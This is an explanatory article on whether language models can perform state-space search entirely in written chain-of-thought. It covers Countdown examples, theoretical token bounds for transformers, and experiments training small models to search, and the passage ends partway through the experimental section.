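# Can language models search a state space in written chain-of-thought?

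## What it means to search a state space in text

State-space search is a family of methods in computer science for solving problems by trying a move, seeing where it leads, and going back to try another if it leads nowhere. Route planners, chess programs and puzzle solvers all use some form of it. A conventional program carries out the search with data structures built for the purpose. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt the same search by writing it out in words and numbers.

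A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It produces one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including both the question and what the model has already written. Chain-of-thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and a trace is the full chain-of-thought for one problem. Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains-of-thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

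Many models can also use tools. The model writes code or a request, an outside program runs it, and the result comes back into the text. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, mention two early designs: one hands calculation to code the model has written, and the other alternates reasoning with calls to outside systems. End-to-end text reasoning means solving a problem wholly in chain-of-thought, without tools.

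### States, moves and goals

A state is a complete description of where a problem stands at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. Lu and colleagues define a problem by the set of all possible states, a rule that gives the states reachable from each state in one move, a starting state, and a set of goal states. The states and the moves between them make up the state space.

One example is the number game Countdown, which Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used in *Stream of Search (SoS)* for experiments on written search. The player gets a few numbers and must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. A state is the list of numbers still in play. A move picks two of them and replaces them with the result of one operation, so every move shortens the list by one. The goal is a list that contains only the target.

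The difficulty of a search depends on the branching factor, which is the number of moves available from a typical state, and on depth, which is the number of moves between a state and the start. With N numbers in play, a Countdown player has up to 4 × N(N−1)/2 moves, which is 12 for three numbers, 24 for four and 40 for five. Multiplying the moves available at each step gives at most 48 complete sequences of moves for a game that starts with three numbers, 1,152 for four and 46,080 for five.

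### How a program searches

In *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth (2023) give one procedure that covers most search methods. The program keeps a frontier of states it has reached but not yet fully explored, each stored with the path that led there. The frontier starts with only the start state. The program repeatedly removes one path from the frontier and returns it as the answer if it ends in a goal. Otherwise, the program extends the path by every legal move and adds the longer paths to the frontier. If the frontier is empty, no solution exists. The procedure doesn't specify which path to remove next, and search methods differ mainly in how they choose it.

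Depth-first search takes the most recently added path, so it follows one line of play to its end before trying an alternative. When the line fails, the program backtracks to the most recent state with an untried move. Breadth-first search takes the path added earliest, so it examines everything one move from the start, then everything two moves away, and so on. It finds a solution with the fewest moves whenever a solution exists, whereas depth-first search can run forever if the moves lead round in a circle. But breadth-first search needs far more memory. Under the bounds in Poole and Mackworth's *Uninformed Search Strategies*, a search with ten moves per state that has reached a path of 20 moves has at most 180 other paths waiting if it is depth-first, and at least 10<sup>19</sup> if it is breadth-first.

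Different sequences of moves often arrive at the same state. A program can keep a record of the states it has explored, called a visited set, and drop any path that ends in one of them. Poole and Mackworth, in *Pruning the Search Space*, note that a hash function, which turns a state into a storage address, lets the program do this check in constant time however long the record is. But the record can be enormous, and keeping it would cancel the memory advantage of depth-first search. Depth-first programs therefore often check only whether a state is already on the current path, which stops them going in circles.

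None of this uses knowledge of where the goal is likely to be. A heuristic supplies that knowledge, as a rule or learned judgement about which moves look promising. Poole and Mackworth's chapter on *Informed (Heuristic) Search* defines a heuristic function as an estimate of the cost of getting from a state to a goal, which a program can use to decide what to explore first. One of the heuristics that Gandhi and colleagues use for Countdown is the gap between the target and the sum of the remaining numbers. It works perfectly for reaching 10 from 2, 3 and 5, because three of the possible first moves leave two numbers that add up to 10, and adding them reaches the goal. It misleads when the target is 25. The only solution is 2+3=5 and then 5×5, but 5 and 5 add up to 10, and three other pairs with larger sums look closer although none of them can reach 25.

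### One search, written out

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, work through the case with target 10. If no result may be negative or fractional, the numbers 2, 3 and 5 allow nine first moves and 32 ways of finishing the game. Three of the 32 give 10, and all three are the sum 2+3+5 taken in a different order. The depth-first program in their example visits this part of the tree:

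```
[2, 3, 5]
 ├── 2×5=10 → [3, 10]
 │     ├── 3+10=13    dead end
 │     └── 10−3=7     dead end
 ├── 2×3=6  → [5, 6]
 │     ├── 5+6=11     dead end
 │     └── 6−5=1      dead end
 └── 2+3=5  → [5, 5]
       └── 5+5=10     goal
```

The state [3, 10] contains the target but is not a solution, because the 3 is still unused. The program also skips the legal moves 3×10 and 5×6, because its heuristic discards any state whose sum is more than 10 away from the target. It stops without trying six other first moves.

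A tree has two dimensions and a chain-of-thought has one. To write the search as text, the writer must put the branches one after another and mark each return:

```
 1  Target 10. Numbers: 2, 3, 5.
 2  Try 2×5=10. Now 3, 10.
 3  3+10=13. Not 10.
 4  Back to 3, 10.
 5  10−3=7. Not 10.
 6  Back to 2, 3, 5.
 7  Try 2×3=6. Now 5, 6.
 8  5+6=11. Not 10.
 9  Back to 5, 6.
10  6−5=1. Not 10.
11  Back to 2, 3, 5.
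12  Try 2+3=5. Now 5, 5.
13  5+5=10. Goal.
```

The designer of such a format has to choose which parts of the search to write out. Gandhi and colleagues, whose format Zhang's group adopted, write out the current state, the goal, the returns to earlier states, the goal checks and the order of exploration. They leave out the heuristic and the decisions to discard a state. Likewise, nothing in the trace above shows why 3×10 is missing, so a reader who sees only the text cannot tell whether it was left out deliberately or overlooked.

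### What a program stores and a model must recover

At line 11, a program only has to take the next untried move from its stack, a list from which it always removes the newest entry first. A model that has just written line 11 has no such list. To write line 12 correctly, it has to work out from the earlier text that it has returned to the start, that lines 2 and 7 already used two of the first moves, and that 2+3 is still available.

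| What the search needs | Conventional program | Model working in text |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | A stored value, updated exactly at each move | The last state in the text, copied and altered without a slip |
| The untried moves | A stack or queue | An inference from everything written since each choice |
| The visited set | A look-up in constant time | A comparison with all the states written so far |
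| The result of a move | Computed by code | Predicted by the model |

State tracking is the ability to keep the current state exactly right through a sequence of moves, and it covers the first and last rows of the table. Gandhi and colleagues stress that their trained model has to simulate each move and do the arithmetic itself, while the programs it learned from get the result of each move from code.

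Backtracking adds another difficulty. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model must find the branch it suspended most recently in a flat sequence, where that branch may be far back. The model returns to branches in the order that nested brackets close, with the last one opened closing first. The trace records where each return goes, but the model selects the destination internally, without writing out the computation. Zhang and colleagues' format restates the full list of numbers at every return, which brings the old state back into the most recent text but uses more tokens.

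Depth-first search needs little memory because a program can erase a branch once it has failed, but a plain chain-of-thought keeps every failed branch. Its length therefore grows with the number of states visited rather than the depth of the search. For Countdown with five numbers, Gandhi and colleagues put the length at up to 60,000 tokens.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models make some characteristic errors because they lack certain data structures. Without a stack, a model may return to the wrong state, and without a visited set, it may explore the same states repeatedly. They inferred these potential causes from what the models wrote, not from examining the models' internal workings. Written search is still possible without a dedicated memory. As long as the trace fits in the context window, it contains everything the model needs to reconstruct the frontier and the visited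 set, and Gandhi's group trained a small model to produce such searches. The difficulty is recovering the right item every time over hundreds or thousands of steps.

### Systematic exploration

Lu and colleagues propose a definition of doing this well. They treat a trace as a sequence of states beginning at the start, and call the exploration systematic if it has three properties:

- Validity: every step from one state to the next obeys the rules of the problem.
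- Effectiveness: the trace contains at least one goal.
- Necessity: every state in the trace is needed. Cutting a state out, alone or together with others, must either break the chain of legal steps or lose a goal or a dead end.

A dead end, in their sense, is a state that is not a goal and from which every reachable state has already appeared. Dead ends count towards necessity, so a search can try wrong paths first and still meet the definition. Lines 2 to 11 of the Countdown trace are not used in the final answer, but they are necessary because they rule out possibilities. Trying 2×5 again would violate necessity, using the 5 twice would violate validity, and giving up at line 11 would violate effectiveness.

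Taken literally, the definition makes line 4 illegal, because no move in Countdown turns 13 back into 3 and 10, so returning to an earlier state has to count as a permitted step. The definition also excludes a flawless search of a problem that has no solution. For example, no combination of 2, 3 and 5 gives 100, and a trace that proved this by trying everything would still fail the test of effectiveness. A model that wrote only 2+3=5 and 5+5=10 would pass all three tests, whether it had reasoned its way there or guessed. One good trace is therefore weak evidence that a model searches systematically. The evidence has to come from many problems, including ones too large to solve with a lucky first guess.

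### Finding, carrying out and checking

Tests of language models on puzzles often report a single success rate, and that number can mix three abilities.

Finding a solution means discovering a sequence of moves that nobody has supplied. This does not always require search. Most adults see at once that 2, 3 and 5 add up to 10, and a model may recognise a familiar pattern in the same way. A correct answer to a small problem is therefore weak evidence that the model searched.

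Carrying out a procedure means following known instructions exactly, such as running depth-first search by hand or executing a recipe that is guaranteed to solve a certain puzzle. This requires accurate state tracking throughout, but no insight. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024) tested whether worked examples of a procedure would teach the language models of the time to apply it to a classical planning problem. The examples helped, but the gains disappeared quickly once the problems became larger or more general than the examples, even though the same procedure still solved them.

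Checking a solution means confirming that a proposed sequence is legal and ends at the goal. For Countdown with three numbers, that takes two arithmetic operations and a check of which numbers were used. Yes-or-no problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, some of these problems have no quick method of solution. Confirming that a problem has no solution can take much longer than checking a proposed one, because the checker may have to search the whole space again.

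Researchers can assign the three abilities to different parts of a system. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), GPT-4 proposed partial solutions and judged how promising they were, while an ordinary breadth-first or depth-first algorithm decided what to explore next. Good results from this arrangement are evidence about the model's proposals and judgements, but they don't show whether the model could have kept track of the frontier on its own.

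The question for end-to-end text reasoning is whether a language model can search reliably when it does all the work in text. The model must choose moves, work out their results, remember what it has tried, return to the right place and recognise the goal, without running code or using an outside program to store the frontier. Its search is reliable only if it still works as the branching factor and depth grow, on problems whose answers it cannot simply recognise.

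## Theory: how many tokens a written search needs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw information from earlier positions. Each pass through the stack produces one token, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard problems. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass can perform, the model has to write intermediate tokens, each of which becomes input for the next pass. Theorists have worked out which problems transformers can solve this way and, for a basic form of search, how fast the number of tokens must grow with the size of the problem.

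### What written steps make possible

A state space is a graph whose vertices are the states and whose edges are the moves from one state to another. A puzzle has a solution if some path leads from the start to a goal, so deciding whether it has one is a reachability problem.

A transformer that must answer immediately probably cannot solve reachability in general. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nearly all known results place such transformers inside TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input grows. Reachability in directed graphs, where each edge runs one way, lies outside TC<sup>0</sup> unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

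Writing removes the barrier because a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any algorithm by reading and writing symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. The transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so it records each action in the text. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, it adds up all the moves so far to get the current cell, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. If the machine starts on cell 0 and moves right, right and left, it is back on cell 1, and the symbol there is the one it wrote just before its second move. A model that backtracks in a search trace must similarly use its earlier text to work out which state it has returned to.

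How much this helps depends on the length of the chain. If the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, a transformer still cannot solve reachability in directed graphs, again assuming a standard conjecture. A number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length is enough. If the number of steps can grow polynomially, meaning as any fixed power of the input's length, the transformers in Merrill and Sabharwal's analysis can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

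These proofs use an idealised form of attention, and arithmetic whose precision increases with the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes closer to real models by using low-precision arithmetic. Its transformers still need only about t tokens for t machine steps, but their number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the length of the longest run. A transformer of fixed size can also run any algorithm, but it may need many more tokens. In one design that *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) reviews, the number of tokens for each machine step is at least proportional to the memory the machine uses.

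### A depth-first search in two layers

*Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) describes a transformer that carries out depth-first search directly, which is less roundabout than simulating a Turing machine. It has two layers and two attention heads, which are units that each pick out information from the text separately. At every step, the first layer counts the unvisited neighbours of the current vertex. If there are any, the search moves forward; otherwise it backtracks. In the second layer, one head looks up the next unvisited neighbour and the other looks up the parent, the vertex from which the search first reached the current one. Only the head that fits the decision is active. The model then writes out the new current vertex with its parent, its neighbours and the updated visited set.

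The number of steps in the search is at most proportional to the number of vertices plus the number of edges. On a tree with n vertices, the search takes 2(n−1) steps because it crosses each of the n−1 edges once going down and once coming back. Dutta and colleagues also built a transformer for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which includes breadth-first search as a special case. This transformer takes only one step for each vertex after the start, because attention can compare all the unvisited vertices at once and select the nearest.

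The step counts are low partly because each step holds so much. For a graph with n vertices, the depth-first design writes a list of 6n+3 numbers at each step, which has room for the whole visited set. A language model must instead choose each token from a fixed vocabulary. The 8-puzzle, a 3×3 board with eight numbered sliding tiles and one gap, has 181,440 positions reachable from any starting position, so one step of the design would need more than a million numbers. The design also expects its input to list every vertex with all its neighbours, but someone solving a puzzle gets only the starting position and the rules, and has to work out the neighbours.

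Zhang and colleagues, who studied written Countdown searches, reached a more pessimistic result for models with few layers. They assumed that the model must work out its place in the search tree within a single pass, and derived a minimum error rate for trees deeper than a certain multiple of the number of layers. The depth-first design avoids this limit because each step states the current vertex and its parent, so the model never has to reconstruct how the branches nest.

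### Existence is not learning

Dutta and colleagues set the weights, the numbers inside their transformer, by hand. A real model gets its weights from training, which may not find a solution even where one exists. For example, some theoretical transformers can solve parity, deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of 1s, without writing anything. But as Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, trained transformers consistently struggle with long strings unless they write out intermediate steps. Flipping any single bit flips the answer, and earlier work found that training has trouble finding the weights for such a sensitive function.

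A model can compute the parity of a bit string by writing the running parity after each bit, because each step then depends only on the last parity and one new bit. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, some with shortened chains. The models still succeeded when the chain contained only every second or third running parity, but not when the gaps were much larger. Chains of meaningless dots helped much less, even when they were far longer than the string, so the benefit came mainly from the content of the tokens and not from the extra passes through the model.

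*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) found the same dependence in a state-tracking task called the word problem of a finite group. An example is working out the order of a few cards after a list of shuffles. Small transformers trained from scratch were perfectly accurate for lists of every length when they had a chain, and fell to chance when the experimenters erased it. Larger reasoning models also fell to the baseline without their chains, and a chain of limited length helped them less as the list grew.

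So training can produce reliable step-by-step state tracking, at least on narrow tasks. Search also requires choosing between branches and backtracking, and results there are weaker. Two of the larger transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on written Countdown searches reached accuracies of only 42% and 54%.

### The bounded attention prefix oracle

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied how long a chain of thought has to be, using a simplified model of a transformer called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which they introduced in 2025. BAPO assumes that a transformer's main limit in producing a single token is how much information can travel through the text to the final position.

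Take any text and cut it anywhere into a first part, the prefix, and a last part, the suffix. A BAPO has three components:

1. The prefix oracle reads only the prefix and condenses it into a summary of a bits. It cannot take the suffix into account, because each position in a language model draws only on earlier positions.
2. The attention function uses the suffix to give every token in the prefix a score. The b tokens with the highest scores get through.
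3. The suffix oracle combines the summary, those b tokens and the whole suffix into an answer.

The answer must be right wherever the cut falls and whichever tokens get through when scores tie. The components may compute anything, even things no real computer could, and the only restriction is on what crosses the cut. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

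Parity is BAPO-easy because the summary needs only one bit, the parity of the prefix, which the suffix oracle can combine with the parity of the suffix. Looking up the item at a given position in a list is also easy, because a single attended token supplies the answer. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is hard, because no fixed-size summary can record the difference between the two counts for strings of every length. Reachability is also hard.

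With a chain-of-thought, the BAPO produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until it stops. The token complexity of a problem is the number of tokens that the best BAPO of fixed bandwidth needs on the worst input of a given size.

### Why reachability needs a long chain

Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the token complexity of reachability is at least proportional to the number of edges. They suppose that some BAPO solves the problem with far fewer tokens, then construct two graphs that have different answers but look identical to that BAPO at every step. The BAPO writes the same chain and gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

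The construction begins with several separate paths of equal length, each with its own start and target. The prefix is the list of edges, and the suffix is a question, such as whether the third start leads to the fifth target. Swapping the ends of some edges partway along the paths changes which start leads to which target.

For each token the BAPO might write, the researchers find the edges that would get the highest attention scores and fix them in place as decoys. The decoys are the same in every version of the graph, so attending to them reveals nothing about which version it is. Each written token uses up only a limited number of edges. If the chain is short compared with the number of edges, more than half of the edges are still free, and at some stage along the paths several free edges lie side by side. Rearranging these produces more graphs than there are possible summaries, so two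 of the graphs must share a summary. The BAPO then has the same summary, decoys and question for both.

In the smallest case, with a one-bit summary and one attended token, the construction uses six paths. At some stage along them, at least three edges are free. Three edges can connect to their endpoints in six ways, but a one-bit summary has only two values. There are 36 possible questions and two possible summaries, so each written token uses up at most 72 decoys. The proof reaches a contradiction for any chain with fewer tokens than 1/144 of the number of edges, so a graph with 14,400 edges needs at least 100 tokens. A wider summary or more attended tokens makes this fraction smaller, so the theorem establishes how the minimum grows but not how many tokens a particular graph requires.

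The graphs in this proof have no branches, so the tokens are used to follow long paths. Tomlinson and colleagues' result on another task, pointer chasing, fits this reading. Each item in a list gives the position of another item, and the solver has to follow k of these pointers. A BAPO can do this with k tokens, however long the list is. The reachability theorem therefore bounds the tokens needed to follow a deep path more than the tokens needed to try alternatives, and no theorem here shows that a model must write out every state of a puzzle.

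For an upper bound, Tomlinson and colleagues give a search procedure that solves reachability with a number of tokens proportional to the square of the number of vertices. After each visit, it lists all the vertices again, marking which ones it has visited and which are waiting to be visited. In graphs where most vertices link directly to most others, the number of edges also grows as the square of the number of vertices, so the procedure matches the lower bound. For sparser graphs, which include those of most puzzles, a gap remains between the two bounds.

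Amiri and colleagues had already found a similar bound under hard attention, an idealisation in which each head draws on exactly one earlier position. In that model, reachability in graphs without cycles needs a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of vertices. Parity needs a chain as long as the string under hard attention but no chain in a BAPO. Trained transformers struggle with parity, so BAPO misses at least one source of difficulty. Because the two models give similar bounds for reachability, that result is less likely to be an accident of either set of assumptions.

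### A test on two deployed models

Tomlinson and colleagues tested the prediction that chains grow with problem size on the December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The models had to decide whether a string had more 1s than 0s, whether two numbers in a list added up to a target in clock arithmetic, and whether one vertex of a directed graph was reachable from another. The problem size n ran from 5 to 101, and the graphs had n vertices and at most 3n edges. At each size, the answer was yes for 250 problems and no for another 250.

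With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance. At its low, medium and high reasoning settings, it got nearly everything right, and the length of its hidden reasoning grew roughly in proportion to n. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell to chance with a budget of 128 tokens, the minimum it allows. With an unrestricted budget, it used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens at n = 101 on the bit-counting and number-pair tasks, but got only about three-quarters of the larger bit-counting problems right.

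Token use that grows in proportion to n would be weak evidence alone, because a model that comments on each input item would show that growth on any task. The control tasks strengthen the case. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at finding the largest number in a list and at comparing two bit strings, both of which are BAPO-easy. With reasoning on, its token use levelled off as the inputs grew.

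To test tight budgets, the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to reason in its visible answer, in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. With 50 or 100 words, the model recovered only part of the accuracy it had lost without hidden reasoning on the number-pair and reachability tasks, and it did worse as the problems grew. With 200 words, it was nearly perfect on both tasks even at n = 101. A fixed budget can therefore be enough for every problem size tested but too small for larger ones. The result also suggests that the model's hidden reasoning was longer than these tasks required.

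On the bit-counting task, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step in its visible answer, or jumped straight to a total that was sometimes wrong. Tomlinson and colleagues conclude that when a problem splits into easy steps, a model may not take them, even if the prompt spells them out. GPT-5.2 did better on reachability, where a bare request to think step by step was enough to make it search the graph. When the prompt explicitly asked for breadth-first or depth-first search, one of its traces repeated the whole list of visited vertices as the search advanced, until the list had 12 entries. Repeating the list after each of n visits means writing n(n+1)/2 entries in total, which is 78 for 12 vertices and 5,050 for 100.

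### What a complete search costs

The input contained the graph in these tests, but a puzzle's input is just a few numbers or one board, and the model has to generate the graph, which can be vastly larger. A bound that grows with the length of the input is then no help, but it is easy to calculate how many tokens one method, writing out every state, would need.

Suppose each state takes 30 tokens, enough for the move, its result, the new state and a verdict. Countdown with four numbers has 24 possible first moves, then 12, then 4, so a complete search visits 24 + 24×12 + 24×12×4 = 1,464 states after the start, which takes about 44,000 tokens. With five numbers, it visits 40 + 40×24 + 40×24×12 + 40×24×12×4 = 58,600 states, which takes about 1.76 million tokens.

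| Problem | States | Tokens at 30 per state |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, four numbers | 1,464 | about 44,000 |
| Countdown, five numbers | 58,600 | about 1.76 million |
| Countdown, six numbers | 3,516,060 | about 105 million |
| 8-puzzle | 181,440 | about 5.4 million |

Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window. The complete search for four numbers would take up about a sixth of it. The search for five numbers would need nearly seven such windows, and the search for the 8-puzzle would need 21.

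The Countdown figures count every sequence of moves separately, even when two sequences lead to the same numbers. The 8-puzzle figure counts each position once, which assumes a perfect visited set. The gap has two possible moves from a corner, three from an edge and four from the centre, which gives an average of about 2.7 moves per position and 483,840 moves across all positions. A model that wrote down the result of every move before noticing repeated positions would need about 14.5 million tokens.

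### Why cost grows faster than length

To produce a token, attention compares the current position with every earlier one, so a chain of L tokens takes about L²/2 comparisons for each head in each layer. Models usually store their intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recalculating them, but as Tomlinson and colleagues point out, the computation for attention still grows quadratically. The four-number search takes just under a billion comparisons per head in each layer, and the five-number search, whose chain is 40 times longer, takes about 1.5 trillion, or 1,600 times as many. The rest of the computation is the same for every token, so total computation grows almost linearly while chains are short, and attention dominates when they are long. Merrill and Sabharwal have a similar reservation about their own theorem, because they expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial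 number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

### How pruning and heuristics cut the numbers

A search rarely has to visit every state. It can stop at the first solution, and if there is only one, in a random place, the search will on average reach it about halfway through. The rules of the game may also remove moves. The numbers 2, 3 and 5 give 60 states in full, but only 41 if results may not be negative or fractional. The depth-first program that found 10 from these numbers visited eight states with its heuristic.

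The savings multiply when a heuristic cuts moves at every level. If it keeps only half of the moves at each state of five-number Countdown, the search has 20 + 20×12 + 20×12×6 + 20×12×6×2 = 4,580 states and needs about 137,000 tokens instead of 1.76 million. Keeping only the best five moves at each state (or all four at the last level, where there are only four) leaves 655 states and about 20,000 tokens. With a perfect heuristic, the model would write four states, or about 120 tokens. In the 8-puzzle, no position is more than 31 moves from the goal, so a perfect heuristic would reduce the search from 5.4 million tokens to at most about 930.

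These savings require the model to reject a move without writing it out, so it must judge the move within the forward passes that produce a few tokens. A heuristic can also discard the only solution, as the sum heuristic may when the target is 25 instead of 10. A search that must prove that no solution exists can skip a branch only if the branch is guaranteed to contain none.

### Problems with no short chain

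For some families of problems, a transformer probably cannot always find the answer with a chain of manageable length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP. Suppose a transformer could solve an NP-hard problem with chains of polynomial length. An ordinary computer can run the transformer, and each token takes time at most proportional to the square of the length of the text. The computer would therefore solve the problem in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. If P ≠ NP, no transformer can solve an NP-hard problem with chains of polynomial length.

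Tomlinson and colleagues make this argument only for transformers. It does not apply to BAPOs, whose components can compute things that no computer can. It applies equally to ordinary search programs, which also need more than polynomial time on the worst cases of NP-hard problems. A program uses much less computation per state than a written search, so it can handle larger problems before the search becomes impractical. The argument also concerns only families of problems that grow without limit. The 8-puzzle has a fixed number of positions, so NP-hardness does not apply to it.

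### What worst-case bounds leave open

All these bounds describe the hardest input of each size, and typical inputs can be far easier. For example, one 25-vertex graph that Tomlinson and colleagues generated had an edge from the start to the target, and GPT-5.2 found the answer by listing the edges of one vertex. A model may also solve most instances of an NP-hard problem quickly, provided it fails or takes too long on some.

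A chain of thought that grows in proportion to the input is practical when the input is small. Even at 30 tokens per edge, a graph with 101 vertices and 303 edges would take about 9,000 tokens. Nobody knows the bandwidth of a real model, so we cannot use the theory to find the input size at which a short chain stops being enough.

The lower bounds apply to models that keep their working in text. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest tools and looped architectures, which run the same layers repeatedly, as possible ways around them. The upper bounds come from hand-built designs that never make a mistake, so they may not hold for trained models. A trained model that writes out 58,600 states can copy a number wrongly or lose its place at any of them.

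## Experiments that train small models to search

Researchers have mostly trained small transformers from random weights, using only search problems, to find out whether training produces weights like those that theorists set by hand.

Developers of large commercial models rarely publish their training data, so when such a model fails at a search, outsiders cannot tell whether it had too little practice or whether a transformer cannot learn the task. Researchers who train a model from scratch control its training data. They can generate hundreds of millions of examples, keep the test problems out of them, and remove shortcuts that give the answer away. If the model still fails, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. Small models also take little enough compute to train many times, and they are simple enough for researchers to study their internal workings.

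### Finding the next step in a graph

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a directed graph without cycles, written as a list of edges in random order, together with a start vertex and a goal vertex. The model had to output only the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal, so the whole search had to happen in a single pass through its layers. To avoid wrong turns in a chain-of-thought that lists only the steps of a solution, a model must likewise work out which branch leads to the goal before it writes each step.

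Proofs in a simple logic have the same structure. If Alice is a mammal, the rules that mammals are warm-blooded and that warm-blooded animals can shiver form a path to the conclusion that Alice can shiver. The rules that mammals have fur and that furry animals shed do not lead to that conclusion. When the researchers rewrote their graphs as sentences of this kind, training had similar results.

The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search from the start to identify the right branch. If the path to the goal has five steps and the longest wrong branch has three, the lookahead is three, because every wrong branch has run out by then. They compared three kinds of training graphs. "Naive" graphs had randomly placed edges, and nearly all had a lookahead of one or two. "Star" graphs had several chains of equal length leading out from the start, with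 the goal at the end of one. "Balanced" graphs were built so that every lookahead was equally common and rules of thumb did not help.

They trained one model on each kind of graph (naive, star and balanced), using 883 million graphs with up to 41 vertices. The naive model did badly at longer lookaheads, even at five steps, which did appear in its training data, though rarely. The star model did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naive ones. The balanced model was nearly perfect on all three kinds. So at this size, the naive model failed because it lacked the right training data. However, a model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12 could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

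### What the network learned to do

To see how the successful models worked, Saparov's group changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes affected the answer. They then altered parts of the input to find out what information each important weight depended on. From this they reconstructed the computation for 2,000 test graphs.

Nearly all the reconstructions fitted one algorithm, called path merging. The network stores a set of reachable vertices for every vertex at once. Each layer expands a vertex's set by adding the set of another vertex at its edge. If one layer establishes that vertex 1 reaches vertex 3 and that vertex 3 reaches vertex 5, the next layer can establish that vertex 1 reaches vertex 5. The sets can double in size at every layer, so six layers could in principle cover paths of up to 64 steps.

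The trained models fell short of this because they often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than their longest training problems required, so they gained nothing by fully doubling the sets. Saparov and colleagues say this is why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on lookaheads slightly beyond that. Path merging involves no backtracking and no written frontier. Its range depends on the number of layers, so a model cannot extend it by taking longer over a hard problem.

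### Larger graphs and written steps

The group next trained eight-layer models on larger and larger graphs. The models' hidden size, which is the number of values that carry information about each token from layer to layer, was 16, compared with thousands in large language models. For each graph size, the researchers trained 14 models from different random weights, with 236 million examples each. The fraction of models that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training data fell almost to zero as the graphs grew.

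Making the networks bigger did not solve this problem. On graphs of 31 vertices, larger models reached a mediocre solution sooner, but the additional training they needed to reach a good one was not clearly related to their size. Some small models learned the task while identical ones failed, so suitable weights existed at those graph sizes, but training reached them only some of the time.

Saparov and colleagues then tested two ways of allowing intermediate steps. In the first, depth-first search, the model received the graph and the sequence of vertices visited so far, and had to predict the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tried, consistent with Dutta's two-layer construction, which also needs only a fixed number of layers. But training became harder as the graphs grew. With 35 vertices, larger models learned from fewer examples but used more total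 computation.

The other test used a method called selection-inference. At each step, the model first selects a visited vertex that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names one such neighbour. The researchers spread the training examples evenly over different frontier sizes and numbers of neighbours, so that large frontiers were not rare. Four-layer models again struggled with larger graphs, and a larger network did not learn more easily at 45 vertices.

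The depth-first test provides limited evidence about written search for two reasons. The trace listed only the vertices in order, so the model had to work out where to backtrack, whereas Dutta's construction writes down the parent and the visited set at every step. The model also predicted one step at a time from a correct history, so the test did not measure whether it could complete a whole search with its own earlier mistakes in the text.

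The researchers conclude that future transformers will not learn to search through standard training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such tiny networks, and they acknowledge that much larger models might learn to search. They also suggest that training on gradually harder problems, or using architectures that repeat their layers, could help.

### Learning from failed attempts

Gandhi's group trained a much larger network, with 250 million parameters, to write out whole searches. They generated 500,000 Countdown problems with four numbers and targets from 10 to 100, and ran one of 12 search programs on each. The programs were variants of depth-first and breadth-first search, guided by either the sum heuristic or the gap between the sum and the nearest factor of the target.

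The model could process at most 4,096 tokens, far fewer than a complete search of a four-number game would take, so the programs pruned heavily. Only 57% of their traces reached a solution. The researchers kept the failed traces in the training data. For comparison, they trained an identical network on 500,000 optimal solutions that contained no search.

On new sets of numbers, the network trained on searches solved 51% of the problems and the one trained on solutions solved 26%, although the second had seen nearly twice as many correct answers. Gandhi and colleagues counted a trace as correct if a valid solution appeared anywhere in it. Traces from the network trained on searches contained about two arithmetic errors on average. This network also did not simply copy one of the search programs it was trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the states it visited overlapped by 0.57 with those of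 the program it resembled most, a depth-first search with the sum heuristic.

Its accuracy was still slightly below the average of the programs it had learned from, so the researchers trained it further in two ways. In the first, the model wrote new traces, and the researchers kept 100,000 correct ones and trained the model on them. They did this three times, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The second used reinforcement learning to reward traces that were correct and short, which raised accuracy by about six points.

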